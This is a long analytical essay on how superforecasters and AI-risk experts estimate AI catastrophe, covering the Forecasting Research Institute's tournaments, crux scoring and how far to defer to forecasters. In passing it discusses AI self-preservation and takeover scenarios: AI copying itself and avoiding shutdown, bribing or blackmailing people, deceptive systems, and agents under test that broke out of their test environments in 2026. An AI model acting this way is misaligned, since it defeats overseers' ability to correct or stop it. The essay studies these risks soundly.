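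But AI progress was already catching up with the new forecasts. One question was about the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI could complete 80% of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and superforecasters expected it to reach 3.5 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May the evaluation organisation METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so about four fifths of the expected rise had happened in under three weeks. Later in the year, Zvi described in *Quickly, There's No Time* how many people moved to earlier dates after another METR report, so the panel's dates from the spring may be out of date too.

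The institute reported that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark by 2028. Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's summary differed greatly from the full report. By July the institute was claiming that several AI models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replies that the comparison uses human forecasts collected only once, in 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but relying on old human forecasts does weaken a claim about who is better now.

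Some questions due to resolve soon can provide only weak evidence about which group is more accurate. In May and June, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in one event by 2050, and the median was 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. Such an event would favour the superforecasters' estimate by only about 1.13 to 1. An older tournament question could provide stronger evidence, but only if the answer is yes. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by about 1.09 to 1. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* also identifies some cruxes that are due to resolve by 2030.

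### Whether the pessimists have a record

Superforecasters' records may be less relevant to AI than they appear, but some of their critics have no scored record at all. Jotto999 made this complaint about Yudkowsky, who had mocked Metaculus users for updating their AI forecasts in "excruciatingly predictable directions" years after he had. Jotto999 wanted forecasters to register predictions in advance, with clear terms and numerical probabilities, and to make enough of them to rule out luck. Without such predictions, a forecaster resembles a financial pundit who always warns of a recession and takes credit whenever markets fall.

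Yudkowsky was right that a forecaster who expects to be at 20% next year should be at 20% now. But a forecaster who seems slow to update may have had a good reason. One Metaculus forecaster wrote that he had moved his date from 2034 to 2026 after DeepMind announced Gato, a single system that could both play games and handle language. Gato settled his doubt that any developer would bother to combine those abilities in one system, as the question required.

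Yudkowsky said he avoided giving dates because he feared that putting probabilities into words would make them "stupider than my intuitions", and that talking about AGI timelines harmed people's mental health. Jotto999 replied that practice improves stated probabilities, and that someone who never tests his intuitions can't know how good they are. Tetlock's volunteers showed that practice does help, though they practiced on questions with quick answers.

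Daniel Kokotajlo objected that Yudkowsky had never claimed to have a great forecasting record, only to understand AI better than most Metaculus users. Jotto999 then changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo made the same claim about his own understanding of AGI, but he still thought it reasonable for outsiders to defer to Metaculus over him or Yudkowsky, since few of the relevant questions had resolved.

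Attempts to grade Yudkowsky's old arguments show why Jotto999 wanted clear terms, since readers can score his debate with the economist Robin Hanson for either man depending on which claims they think matter. The two debated whether AI could suddenly become powerful enough for a small group to take over the world, and Yudkowsky believed he had come off better. Hanson had predicted that machines would use a hand-built database of facts well before they could use ordinary human writing, and language models have shown the opposite. Paul Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky looked better on the general importance of AI and on how general the methods would be. But he thought a takeover by a handful of people looked even less likely than it had at the time of the debate, because AI projects now cost billions of dollars.

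Some critics judged Yudkowsky by two standards at once, saying that he had no forecasting record, because his predictions were too vague to score, and also that his record was poor. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) makes the second criticism, using examples of his past views about technology to argue against deferring to him. Its author formed a lower opinion of Yudkowsky's judgement after reading old papers and mailing lists, but later conceded that the essay had not explained how the examples were chosen. A few predictions picked from two decades of writing are hard to interpret, whether they are good or bad.

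Yudkowsky has at least one clear success. Longterm Wiki lists a formal bet from 2021 in which he gave more than a 16% chance that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The superforecasters gave gold-level performance by then a 2.3% chance, so he assigned about seven times their probability to what happened. But this is only one question, and it was about AI's capabilities rather than whether AI would cause a catastrophe.

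## Whether the sceptics had understood the arguments

Some readers of the 2022 tournament's results thought the superforecasters gave AI extinction a 0.38% chance because they had never taken in the case for catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten suggested that a couple of months, with a dozen other subjects to discuss, might be too short for even a clever person to absorb it. One reader replied that a ten-year-old could understand the basic argument.

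If the sceptics did not understand the arguments for catastrophe, their low estimates are weak evidence against those arguments.

### What participants saw in 2022

Peter McCluskey, the unusually worried superforecaster, gives the fullest account in support of the charge. He thought the tournament spread its debate too thinly over 59 questions. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed. His main success was with a man who was deeply puzzled about how an AI could understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation, and the man began to think the problem might be solvable.

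Even that success is debatable. Another reader objected that Pearl's methods can estimate the size of an effect once someone supplies a map of what causes what, but that nobody has a satisfactory way to learn the map from raw data. The doubter may have exaggerated how little is understood about the problem, but he hadn't simply overlooked a solution.

McCluskey didn't blame only the sceptics. On his account, the superforecasters had never heard the best case for worry. He had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that smart people could think AI was overhyped, and he was unprepared to argue with them. He also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with.

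Other participants described careless answers. One saw people give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. On a tournament question about how many people would live in the future, one forecaster entered a number below 100. Another participant had a teammate who believed humanity could end only if God decided to end it. The same participant said that only about a third of the team joined the discussion, and that some people the organisers counted as superforecasters, the participant included, didn't deserve the name.

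These stories justify ignoring some individual answers, but a few bad answers hardly affect a median. If five of the 88 superforecasters gave worthlessly low estimates, removing them would move the median up by only two or three places in the ranking. The superforecasters were also about as accurate as the experts on the near-term questions that the Forecasting Research Institute later scored.

A participant on the other side had the reverse complaint, that most of the worried people had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning and hadn't engaged with serious criticism of their views. The participant agreed with McCluskey that the tournament wasn't built for detailed argument. That mattered little on subjects where people differed only in degree, but it mattered on AI, where they disagreed about fundamentals.

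Each camp could therefore think the other was uninformed. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) observe that the failure to converge would be puzzling if participants had methodically weighed every clue, but less puzzling if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their existing views. That explanation applies to the experts as much as to the superforecasters.

### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

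The Forecasting Research Institute tested the charge with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

The institute recruited 11 sceptics from the 2022 tournament, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had stood out for explaining their forecasts well. It also recruited 11 people it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%, starting with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy. Most of this worried group were AI safety researchers or general researchers who knew a lot about AI, and several had good forecasting records.

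Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups debated on an online forum, and each participant had a video call with an opponent every fortnight. The institute moderated about 35 of these calls. It also asked the sceptics to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy on why this could be the most important century in history. It arranged three sessions where the sceptics could question specialists in AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant.

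The study defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than most writers do. It counted only human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. A takeover that left billions of people alive but powerless would not count.

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
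|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |
| Worried group | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |

By the end, the sceptics' highest estimate (2%) was close to their opponents' lowest (2.4%), but the groups' medians still differed by a factor of about 170.

The debate caused little of the change in participants' estimates. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three credited the growing response to AI risk from governments and the public after GPT-4 came out that March. One had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans appeared, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to takeover, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, while a sixth raised an estimate only to correct a typing error.

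### Whether each side could explain the other

After the project, the institute asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' answers matched fairly well. Both groups said the sceptics thought that extinction would need many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for worry was mostly theoretical. They also said the worried group thought that AI was advancing fast, that making it safe was technically difficult, and that competition would make developers careless.

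Each side left out something the other thought important. The sceptics did not mention the worried group's argument that survival needs many things to go right. The worried group's main points did not include the sceptics' argument that 2100 is too soon for AI to become that dangerous, though at least two of the worried group's members mentioned elsewhere how slowly businesses adopt new technology. The sceptics were much more likely to say that a small chance of something so terrible justifies caution. One thought governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die in the same way as to a 25% chance.

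Rosenberg and colleagues call the results moderate evidence against the idea that people disagreed because they hadn't understood each other. That seems about right, because someone can state an argument correctly without seeing what follows from it, and some participants still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them. Three of the worried group were dissatisfied with the sceptics, while only one sceptic was dissatisfied with the worried group.

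Anyone who thinks the sceptics lacked some deeper understanding has to explain how to recognise it. If people count as having understood the case only once they are worried, no study could find an informed sceptic. Researchers could test understanding more fairly by asking sceptics to apply the argument to a new example and comparing their answers with those of people who accept it.

### Dates, goals and trust in theory

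The two groups expected similar progress in AI's mental abilities this century. The median probability that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100 was 88% in the worried group and 90% among the sceptics. They disagreed much more about when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

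The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a delay. They thought that even if AI could do more than 95% of human mental tasks, many important tasks would still need people, as had happened with self-driving cars. They also expected physical skills to take machines longer than reasoning, and thought AI would need those skills to control factories and other resources. Some doubted that AI could learn enough from text, and two said they would expect faster progress if it could learn from its senses as people do. The sceptics gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with the worried group's 4%.

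The worried group replied that AI able to match human researchers would quickly produce better AI, and that AI would not need robots because it could act through computers or through people it had bribed or blackmailed.

The sceptics' reasons could easily explain a delay of decades, but it is harder to see how they explain one of several centuries. The exact date is weak evidence, though, because the median of eleven answers is one person's answer, and three sceptics pushed it later by answering "never". The Forecasting Research Institute lists the sceptics' long gap between powerful AI and AI dominance as something it still needs to explain.

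The groups' estimates were much closer over a thousand years. The institute asked about a set of very bad outcomes from AI: human extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| Median chance of at least one very bad outcome | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
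| None of them by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because each figure is a separate median. Overall, the sceptics gave about a 30% chance of a very bad outcome within a thousand years, and the worried group gave about 40%.

This agreement is less complete than it looks, because the groups had different disasters in mind. The sceptics put the chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.02%, and the worried group put it at 12%. But the sceptics thought it more likely that people would misuse AI in a way that caused a large fall in well-being, at 4% against the worried group's 2%. The dates also matter, because a disaster in 2800 leaves plenty of time for prevention. Someone who shares the sceptics' 30% therefore has much less reason for urgency than someone who shares the worried group's 40%.

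The difficulty of killing every person explains some of the difference between the groups' estimates for this century, but far from all of it. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median rose to 1%, while the worried group's was 32%.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about what AI systems would try to do. The sceptics thought few of the goals an AI might have would give it a reason to kill everyone. Some argued that deception takes effort, so a deceptive system would perform worse than an honest one and people would notice. Members of the worried group answered that a system could learn to imitate human behaviour without the thinking behind it, then behave quite differently in an unfamiliar situation. They also thought an AI with almost any large goal would seek the resources people depend on.

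These disputes stemmed from different starting points. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group began with the fact that many large mammals died out when humans, an unusually intelligent species, reached new continents. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would soon die out, while the worried group thought it extraordinary to claim that people would survive alongside machines smarter than themselves.

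One reader of the institute's summary doubted that the worried group's trust in theory was a general outlook. If the group reasoned this way only about AI, it might be special pleading for an idea they were attached to. The study can't settle this because its questions were only about AI.

### How the study scored a crux

Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. The institute turned the most promising into 33 questions for forecasts that would take about ten minutes each, and asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four questions. Participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely they would then consider existential catastrophe. The institute used these answers to calculate how likely they should consider it after a "no".

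Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise her estimate to 28% if it did. If it doesn't, she should lower her estimate to 15.7%, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%. Any other figure would mean she expected her estimate to rise or fall on average, in which case she should change it now.

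The study's first score, the value of information, measures how much an answer would reduce a person's uncertainty on average. For a probability *p*, the uncertainty is:

−*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

Uncertainty is zero when *p* is 0% or 100% and greatest at 50%. Using logarithms to base ten, Alice starts with an uncertainty of 0.217. A "yes" would move her probability to 28%, which is closer to even odds, and increase her uncertainty to 0.258. A "no" would reduce it to 0.189. The average of the two, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.213, so learning the answer would remove about 2% of her uncertainty on average. Some of the worried group's best questions scored about this much.

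A second score, the value of discrimination, measures how much closer the answer to a question would bring two people's views. The study calculated it for all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a worried participant. The question that scored highest was whether METR or a similar evaluation group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

In the middle-ranked pair for this question, a sceptic the study calls Blake started at 0.2% and a worried participant called Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. The gap would widen to about 30 points if the answer were "yes", because Yael would become much more worried and Blake only slightly, and would narrow to about 19 if it were "no". Their combined forecasts give a 22% chance of a "yes", so they should expect a gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than at the start. On the study's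 logarithmic scale, that removes about 5% of their disagreement.

This was among the best cruxes anyone found. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or above. Partly for this reason, almost any question about the next few years will look uninformative when a group of sceptics is this confident.

The results also don't show that twenty such questions would close the gap, because many of the events overlap and participants weren't asked what they would think if several happened together.

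Some cruxes would push the groups further apart. The worried group's most informative question with an answer by 2030 was whether three out of five named safety researchers would halve their estimates of the chance of catastrophe. If they did, the median worried participant would lower their own estimate from 25% to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change theirs. The sceptics' most informative question was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster from 2022 would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more, so both groups were most ready to learn from people like themselves.

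People in the same group could also interpret the same event in opposite ways. The worried group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the sceptics gave 2%. But when participants considered what such growth would mean, ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no difference. Some took it as a sign that AI was becoming powerful enough to be dangerous, and others that people could control very powerful AI.

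The answers could change with a little more thought. In a ten-minute forecast, the median worried participant gave a 37% chance of catastrophe if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After about an hour's work on the question, the group's median fell to 17%, perhaps because members now expected such events to provoke a strong response. The scores are a useful record of what people thought would change their minds, but small differences between them mean little.

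### The choice of sceptics

Some readers found the lack of movement unsurprising, because the institute had selected the sceptics for their low estimates. People who can defend an unusual view well have often already considered and rejected the main objections. One superforecaster claimed to know at least ten others who were very concerned about AI, and the study would not have included them among its sceptics. The sceptics' figure of 0.12% is therefore a poor guide to what superforecasters in general would think after eight weeks of study.

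The worried participants' 20% has the same problem, since the institute selected them for high estimates. Both groups were likely to end the project with unusual views unless the arguments were very persuasive.

Neither the 2022 tournament nor the 2023 study shows what happens when forecasters who weren't chosen for their doubts discuss the arguments in depth. The 2022 superforecasters weren't chosen that way, and people usually cite them in reply because they didn't move towards the experts either. But they are the group accused of having had a shallow debate. The 2023 study had a deeper discussion, but its sceptics were chosen for their doubts.

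In Good Judgment's review of Carlsmith's report, superforecasters had to work through a detailed version of the argument, premise by premise, and their median estimate was 1%. Most of Samotsvety's members had at least read the same report, and their combined estimate was 25%, though for a broader outcome and a later date. It is therefore hard to explain either group's estimate by saying that its members hadn't read the argument.

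### The cruxes in 2026

Most of the cruxes can resolve "yes" at any time but can't resolve "no" until 2030. Much of the obvious progress since 2023 has been in abilities that the sceptics had said would hardly change their minds. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median worried participant gave 10%. The sceptics would put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it didn't. A sceptic who remains unworried after AI proves new theorems is therefore consistent with the original forecast, whether or not that forecast was sensible.

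The question about dangerous autonomous abilities is more important. In 2026 AI agents under test broke into computers outside their test environments, which is much closer to what the sceptics wanted to see than a high score in mathematics. But such an incident doesn't settle the question, because METR or a similar group has to conclude that AI can do all three things outside the laboratory, including avoiding shutdown. If staff can still shut down an agent that gets out of its test environment, it hasn't met that condition.

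The details are also open to dispute. One sceptic pointed out that an AI might have all three abilities "only barely". A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong thought one of the detailed criteria was much harder than the others for the most advanced models, because they run on specialised hardware and meeting the criterion would take a team of human engineers.

Even a clear "yes" would leave most of the disagreement in place. The sceptics' median estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, while the worried group's would stay at about 25%. Some worried participants would be more afraid because dangerous AI had arrived early, but others would be reassured that evaluators had caught it in time.

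Another of the sceptics' better cruxes was whether, by 2030, a developer would disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it showed power-seeking behaviour, such as hacking. The sceptics put the chance at 5% and the worried group put it at 30%. Pausing a system after it hacks something may or may not count as "disabling" it, so this question could also need someone to judge the outcome.

There is better evidence that superforecasters have changed their minds about when AGI will arrive than about how dangerous it will be. Those on the institute's 2026 panel expected AGI earlier than superforecasters had a few years before, but that needn't affect the sceptics' estimates of catastrophe much, since they already thought powerful AI was very likely by 2100. Outsiders also can't easily check whether any of the eleven sceptics has changed their mind, because the study gave participants aliases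 and only some, such as Ted Sanders, have identified themselves.

The sceptics also may not react as they predicted. Members of the worried group often said that new AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, but within weeks a few of them had cut their estimates substantially because governments were paying more attention.

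## How far to move towards forecasters who disagree

A worried reader who accepts that the sceptics understood the case for AI catastrophe still has to decide how far to move towards their low estimates. The reader could defer to the sceptics because of their forecasting records, or move only as far as their reasons are convincing and ignore any estimate backed by a poor argument.

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that people should give almost no weight to the view they personally find most persuasive, and should adopt an idealised consensus of experts in nearly every case. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, explained the appeal of this using the example of people who believe the moon landing was faked. They trust their own judgement over that of experts, and most people wish they wouldn't. Anyone who wishes that, but trusts their own judgement when experts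 disagree with them about AI, is breaking a rule they want others to follow.

The rule works best where experts can catch each other's mistakes. A reader can sensibly believe a mathematician about a theorem without following the proof, because other mathematicians have checked it. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction that way, so a reader has less reason to accept the number without asking for the argument behind it.

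Deferring also requires choosing whom to defer to. A reader who defers completely could end up with the superforecasters' 0.38% or the AI experts' 3% for extinction, or with Samotsvety's 25% for takeover.

People can defer and still tell others their own view of the arguments. *In defence of epistemic modesty* gives the example of someone who would put a claim at 80% on their own judgement, but at 60% after taking account of their peers. Lewis thinks the 80% is usually more helpful to publish, because it avoids double counting. Alexander considered a similar compromise, in which he would generally act on the experts' view but keep his own estimate unchanged.

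### Three people who took the risk seriously

Good Judgment's superforecasters gave Carlsmith's scenario a 1% chance, while he gave it 5%. He wrote in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that he had moved "somewhat" but not heavily. The written reviews he had read hadn't changed his mind much, and he was unsure how far to defer to numbers alone, especially on long-range questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record. He had also already allowed for many thoughtful people considering the risk lower than he does. But he became more sceptical of his own reading of the arguments, partly because financial markets and the views of academic economists also seem to imply a lower chance of explosive growth from AI than he would give.

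Alexander moved further, lowering his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 33% to between 20% and 25%. He found the 2022 tournament hard to dismiss. When he disagrees with experts, he usually argues that their institutions have bad incentives or that they don't understand probability, and neither objection applied here. Peter McCluskey's account of superforecasters who thought AI progress was hype kept him from going lower, because their arguments seemed to him as bad as ones he had often rejected elsewhere. He also said that his intuition threatened to "go on strike in protest" at anything below 20%.

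He joked that he was only following the superforecasters' example, since they had learned that the experts disagreed with them and refused to change their minds. The joke has a point, because anyone who defers to the superforecasters adopts the conclusion of people who didn't defer to the experts.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024), Alexander responded to the study in which 11 sceptics debated 11 worried participants. He said he had lowered his estimate the last time, and wouldn't do so for every new study. His estimate was by then 20%. His decision was mostly reasonable, since all the sceptics came from the 2022 tournament and he had already counted their low estimates once. But one of his reasons for moving so little the first time was that the forecasters had had too little time to absorb the arguments. The study weakened that reason, because these sceptics had much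 longer and Alexander accepted that they understood the other side.

In September 2022, before the results of either superforecaster project came out, Lifland ranked forecasts by how much he trusted them. His list, published with Samotsvety's forecasts, starts with individuals who have great judgement and have spent a lot of time forecasting AI risk, such as Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra. Samotsvety's combined forecasts came second and a combined forecast from superforecasters third. AI experts with good judgement who hadn't thought much about the risk came fourth, though he was unsure where they belonged. He gave little weight to surveys of AI researchers, because he thought most of them didn't see forecasting very powerful AI as their job.

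Lifland admitted he was biased in favour of his own group over the superforecasters. The list also ranks its categories but doesn't give them weights. Following it doesn't necessarily produce a high estimate, since Carlsmith's 5% was well below Samotsvety's 25%. The first category may still lean towards high estimates, because few people spend years forecasting a danger they consider negligible.

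### How much weight Alexander gave the forecasters

One way to measure Alexander's move is to combine the two estimates as odds, as Samotsvety did with its members' forecasts. A 33% chance is odds of about 0.49, and the superforecasters' 0.4% is odds of about 0.004. With equal weights, the combined odds are the square root of the product of the two odds, about 0.044, or a probability of about 4%.

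This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, or log-odds. If the forecasters get a weight of *w*, the formula is:

new log-odds = (1 − *w*) × own log-odds + *w* × forecasters' log-odds

In natural log odds, Alexander started at −0.71 and the superforecasters were at −5.52, a distance of 4.81. Dropping to 25% moved him to −1.10, 8% of the way towards them, and dropping to 20% moved him to −1.39, 14% of the way. He therefore gave the forecasters a weight of roughly 8% to 14%.

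An ordinary average of the probabilities makes the same move look more generous:

| Weight on the forecasters | Result from averaging log-odds | Result from averaging probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 30% |
| 25% | 13% | 25% |
| 50% | 4% | 17% |
| 75% | 1% | 9% |

By the second method, Alexander gave the forecasters a weight of about 25% to 40%. This method suits someone who thinks one side is right about AI but isn't sure which. If Alexander thought there was a one in three chance that the superforecasters were right, his estimate of the risk should have been about 22%, which is within the range he chose for that estimate.

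Averaging log-odds suits someone who thinks both sides are judging the same evidence with some error. If their errors are independent, the standard approach weights each estimate by one divided by its expected squared error. Giving the superforecasters a weight of 8% to 14% then implies that their typical error is about two and a half to three and a half times Alexander's. He didn't claim this, and it would be a bold claim for one person to make about the median of 88 people with excellent records.

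Both calculations assume that the two numbers describe the same outcome, but they may not. The superforecasters' 0.4% was for extinction alone. Alexander also called his 33% a chance of extinction, but in 2024 he described his 20% as "p(doom)", a loose term that some people use for futures in which humanity survives but no longer holds power. If he meant something broader than extinction, the superforecasters' 2.13% for a catastrophe may be a better comparison. An equally weighted average in log-odds would then be about 9%, and his move would amount to giving the superforecasters' estimate a weight of 13% to 22%.

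### Whether the reasons for discounting hold up

Alexander's complaint about weak arguments rests mainly on the account of one participant, McCluskey, who met only a small fraction of the 169 people in the tournament. Someone who starts with an estimate of 33% is also likely to find arguments for 0.4% weak, even when they are good.

Carlsmith read the reviews himself, but he raises a possibility that counts against his own reaction to them. He suspects that the disagreement is more about how much weight each consideration deserves than about which considerations matter. Weighing is harder to argue about, and he thinks it may be successful forecasters' greatest advantage. A superforecaster might give the same reasons as everyone else and still have a better sense of how much they count for.

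Researchers could use old geopolitical forecasts to test whether good explanations go with accurate forecasts. If readers who see only the written explanations can't tell which forecasts turned out well, a poor explanation is little reason to discount a forecast about AI. Alexander was unimpressed by the argument that people have overhyped AI before, but it does use a comparison class, and forecasters who used them in Tetlock's tournament tended to be more accurate. Past hype may still be a poor comparison for what AI is doing now.

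A better reason for Carlsmith to move only a little is that he expected superforecasters to disagree with him. He asked himself whether high numbers from them would have made him more worried or more confident. If so, their low numbers must move him the other way. The size of the move depends on how surprising the low numbers were, and the same rule applies to Alice's estimates in the 2023 study.

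Suppose Carlsmith had been 80% sure that the superforecasters would give a lower estimate than his 5%, and that a similar or higher one would have raised his to 8%. The lower estimate should then move him to 4.25%, because 0.8 × 4.25% + 0.2 × 8% = 5%. If he had thought the two results equally likely, he should move to 2%. He believes he would have considered the low result more likely, but he didn't write down a forecast beforehand, and it is easy to remember a result as less surprising than it was. It is also unclear where in his 5% he had already allowed for other people's doubts. None of his six premises is about other people's opinions, though he may have lowered some of the figures with those opinions in mind.

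Lifland updated somewhat after finding Samotsvety's members less sceptical than he had expected, so worried people do sometimes move when forecasters give high numbers. To be consistent, he should also treat low numbers from superforecasters as some evidence of lower risk, though weaker evidence than low numbers from Samotsvety, which he ranks higher. Alexander didn't say how he would have responded to a high result. If he had thought high and low results equally likely, his fall from 33% to 22.5% would be consistent only if a high result would have raised his estimate to 43.5%.

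Doubts about expertise are harder to apply fairly. A reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that passengers should trust pilots because landing a plane is possible and pilots have the expertise to do it well all the time. Professional stock pickers also know much more than ordinary investors, but their picks do no better than chance. The reader added that some of the reasons stock pickers fail are particular to markets. Still, if forecasting extinction is like picking stocks, neither the superforecasters' 0.4% nor Alexander's 33% is worth much. Doubting the forecasters is therefore a reason for people to keep their own estimate only if they have grounds to think their own judgement is less affected.

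Alexander also can't attribute the whole gap to generalists who don't know the subject, because the tournament's AI experts were far below his figure too. The Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate on near-term questions. A reader who therefore gave them equal weight in log-odds would arrive at about 1%.

A commenter on *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program* argued in March 2024 that effective altruists often overrate superforecasters. Grantmaking involves forecasting what an organisation will achieve, but most people would expect experienced grantmakers to do this much better than superforecasters. Chess experts would obviously be better at predicting the best move in a game. The commenter didn't know where long-range questions about AI fall between geopolitics and chess. They guessed that 30% to 60% of people working full time on AI safety could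 become superforecasters if they put in the time. That would be fairly easy to test, and if the guess held up, there would be much less reason to give superforecasters' views special weight.

Alexander also wondered whether AI is one of those subjects where forecasting skill doesn't help, since superforecasters seem to be split into two camps on it. Half joking, he suggested religion as another such subject. Some religious superforecasters may expect a Day of Judgement while their colleagues don't, and the median of their answers would be of little use.

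### Deference to pessimists

People can also hold high estimates because someone they admire does. In June 2022, Ben Garfinkel warned against this in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Yudkowsky had recently published an essay saying that humanity was almost certain to die and could only hope to "die with dignity". That essay contained no substantial new argument, so Garfinkel took the strong reaction to it as a sign of how much people deferred to Yudkowsky.

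Garfinkel thought deference was reasonable for newcomers, but he saw no good reason to defer to Yudkowsky more than to other clever people who had thought about AI for a long time. He cited Yudkowsky's early forecasts. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and probably destroy humanity. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel called these examples cherry-picked. He later conceded that he hadn't done enough to weigh them against Yudkowsky's long study of the subject, and that this left his main claim under-supported.

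One critic replied that breaking new ground is very different from forecasting next year's events, and that anyone who tries it will have a mixed record. The critic wanted people to defer to Yudkowsky about which ideas to take seriously, while allowing for his overconfidence. Garfinkel answered that effective altruists already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5% or 99%. He argued that being the first to see a danger doesn't make someone the best judge of its size, and can even be a bad sign, since overconfidence is one reason people are early.

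Garfinkel's distinction is the more useful one for choosing a probability. Correcting a probability for overconfidence is also hard. Halving the log-odds turns 99% into about 91%, but it also turns the superforecasters' 0.4% into about 6%, because it pulls every estimate towards 50%, whether or not 50% is a sensible starting point.

Someone who refuses on principle to defer to superforecasters should also try to remove the influence of Yudkowsky or worried friends from their own estimate, though few people could say how large that influence is.

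### The attention the forecasts received

A commenter on Carlsmith's post about the Good Judgment results thought the results deserved more attention. They were a mostly outside check on what many large effective altruist organisations considered the best use of the movement's resources, although the commenter thought some of the superforecasters might be effective altruists. One complaint is weak evidence of neglect, and the 2022 tournament set off long public discussions.

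The March 2024 commenter, by contrast, thought the superforecasters' reviews of Carlsmith's report hadn't been that useful, though better reviews might be. The commenter was also more interested in finding cruxes among AI safety workers than between them and outsiders such as superforecasters, because AI safety workers could act on the results more easily. After someone called this too tribal, the commenter partly agreed and suggested favouring people who had thought deeply about the future of AI. That criterion is fairer, but it could still exclude many people who doubt the danger.

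Alexander wrote that the 2023 study was perhaps "not a resounding success", since the sceptics had barely moved. This drew a sharper complaint from a reader of Astral Codex Ten, who took it as a sign that he judged the experiment by whether it produced the answer he wanted. The complaint is a little unfair, because the study was meant to explore why the groups disagreed, and the worried group hadn't moved far either. Carlsmith's test applies here too, and means asking whether people would have called the study a failure if the sceptics' estimates had risen to 10%.

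One of the sceptics objected to Alexander summarising their position as "no AI risk". The sceptics broadly agreed that even a 0.1% to 1% risk was "frighteningly high" and that the problem was serious and neglected.

In 2026, a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold urged effective altruists to stop funding forecasting, in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive replied in *Comment on “Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It”* that the institute's work had informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their systems, and that it had done commissioned research to guide Coefficient Giving's grants. According to the reply, the 2022 tournament had also helped inspire the funder's call for better tests of AI, because participants expected AI to master most existing ones within a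 few years. The funder used their forecasts about capabilities, but this gives no sign that it lowered its own estimate of the danger.

The chief executive was defending the institute's funding and said that many details had to stay private, so outsiders can't check most of these claims. But the chief executive also admitted being disappointed with how accurately both experts and superforecasters had predicted AI progress. The institute now plans to use its panel to identify the best forecasters on AI. A good record on AI questions would be a stronger reason to defer than one in geopolitics, provided it covers enough questions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post warned that people were already reading too much into a survey with few questions in which two AI safety researchers placed second and third.

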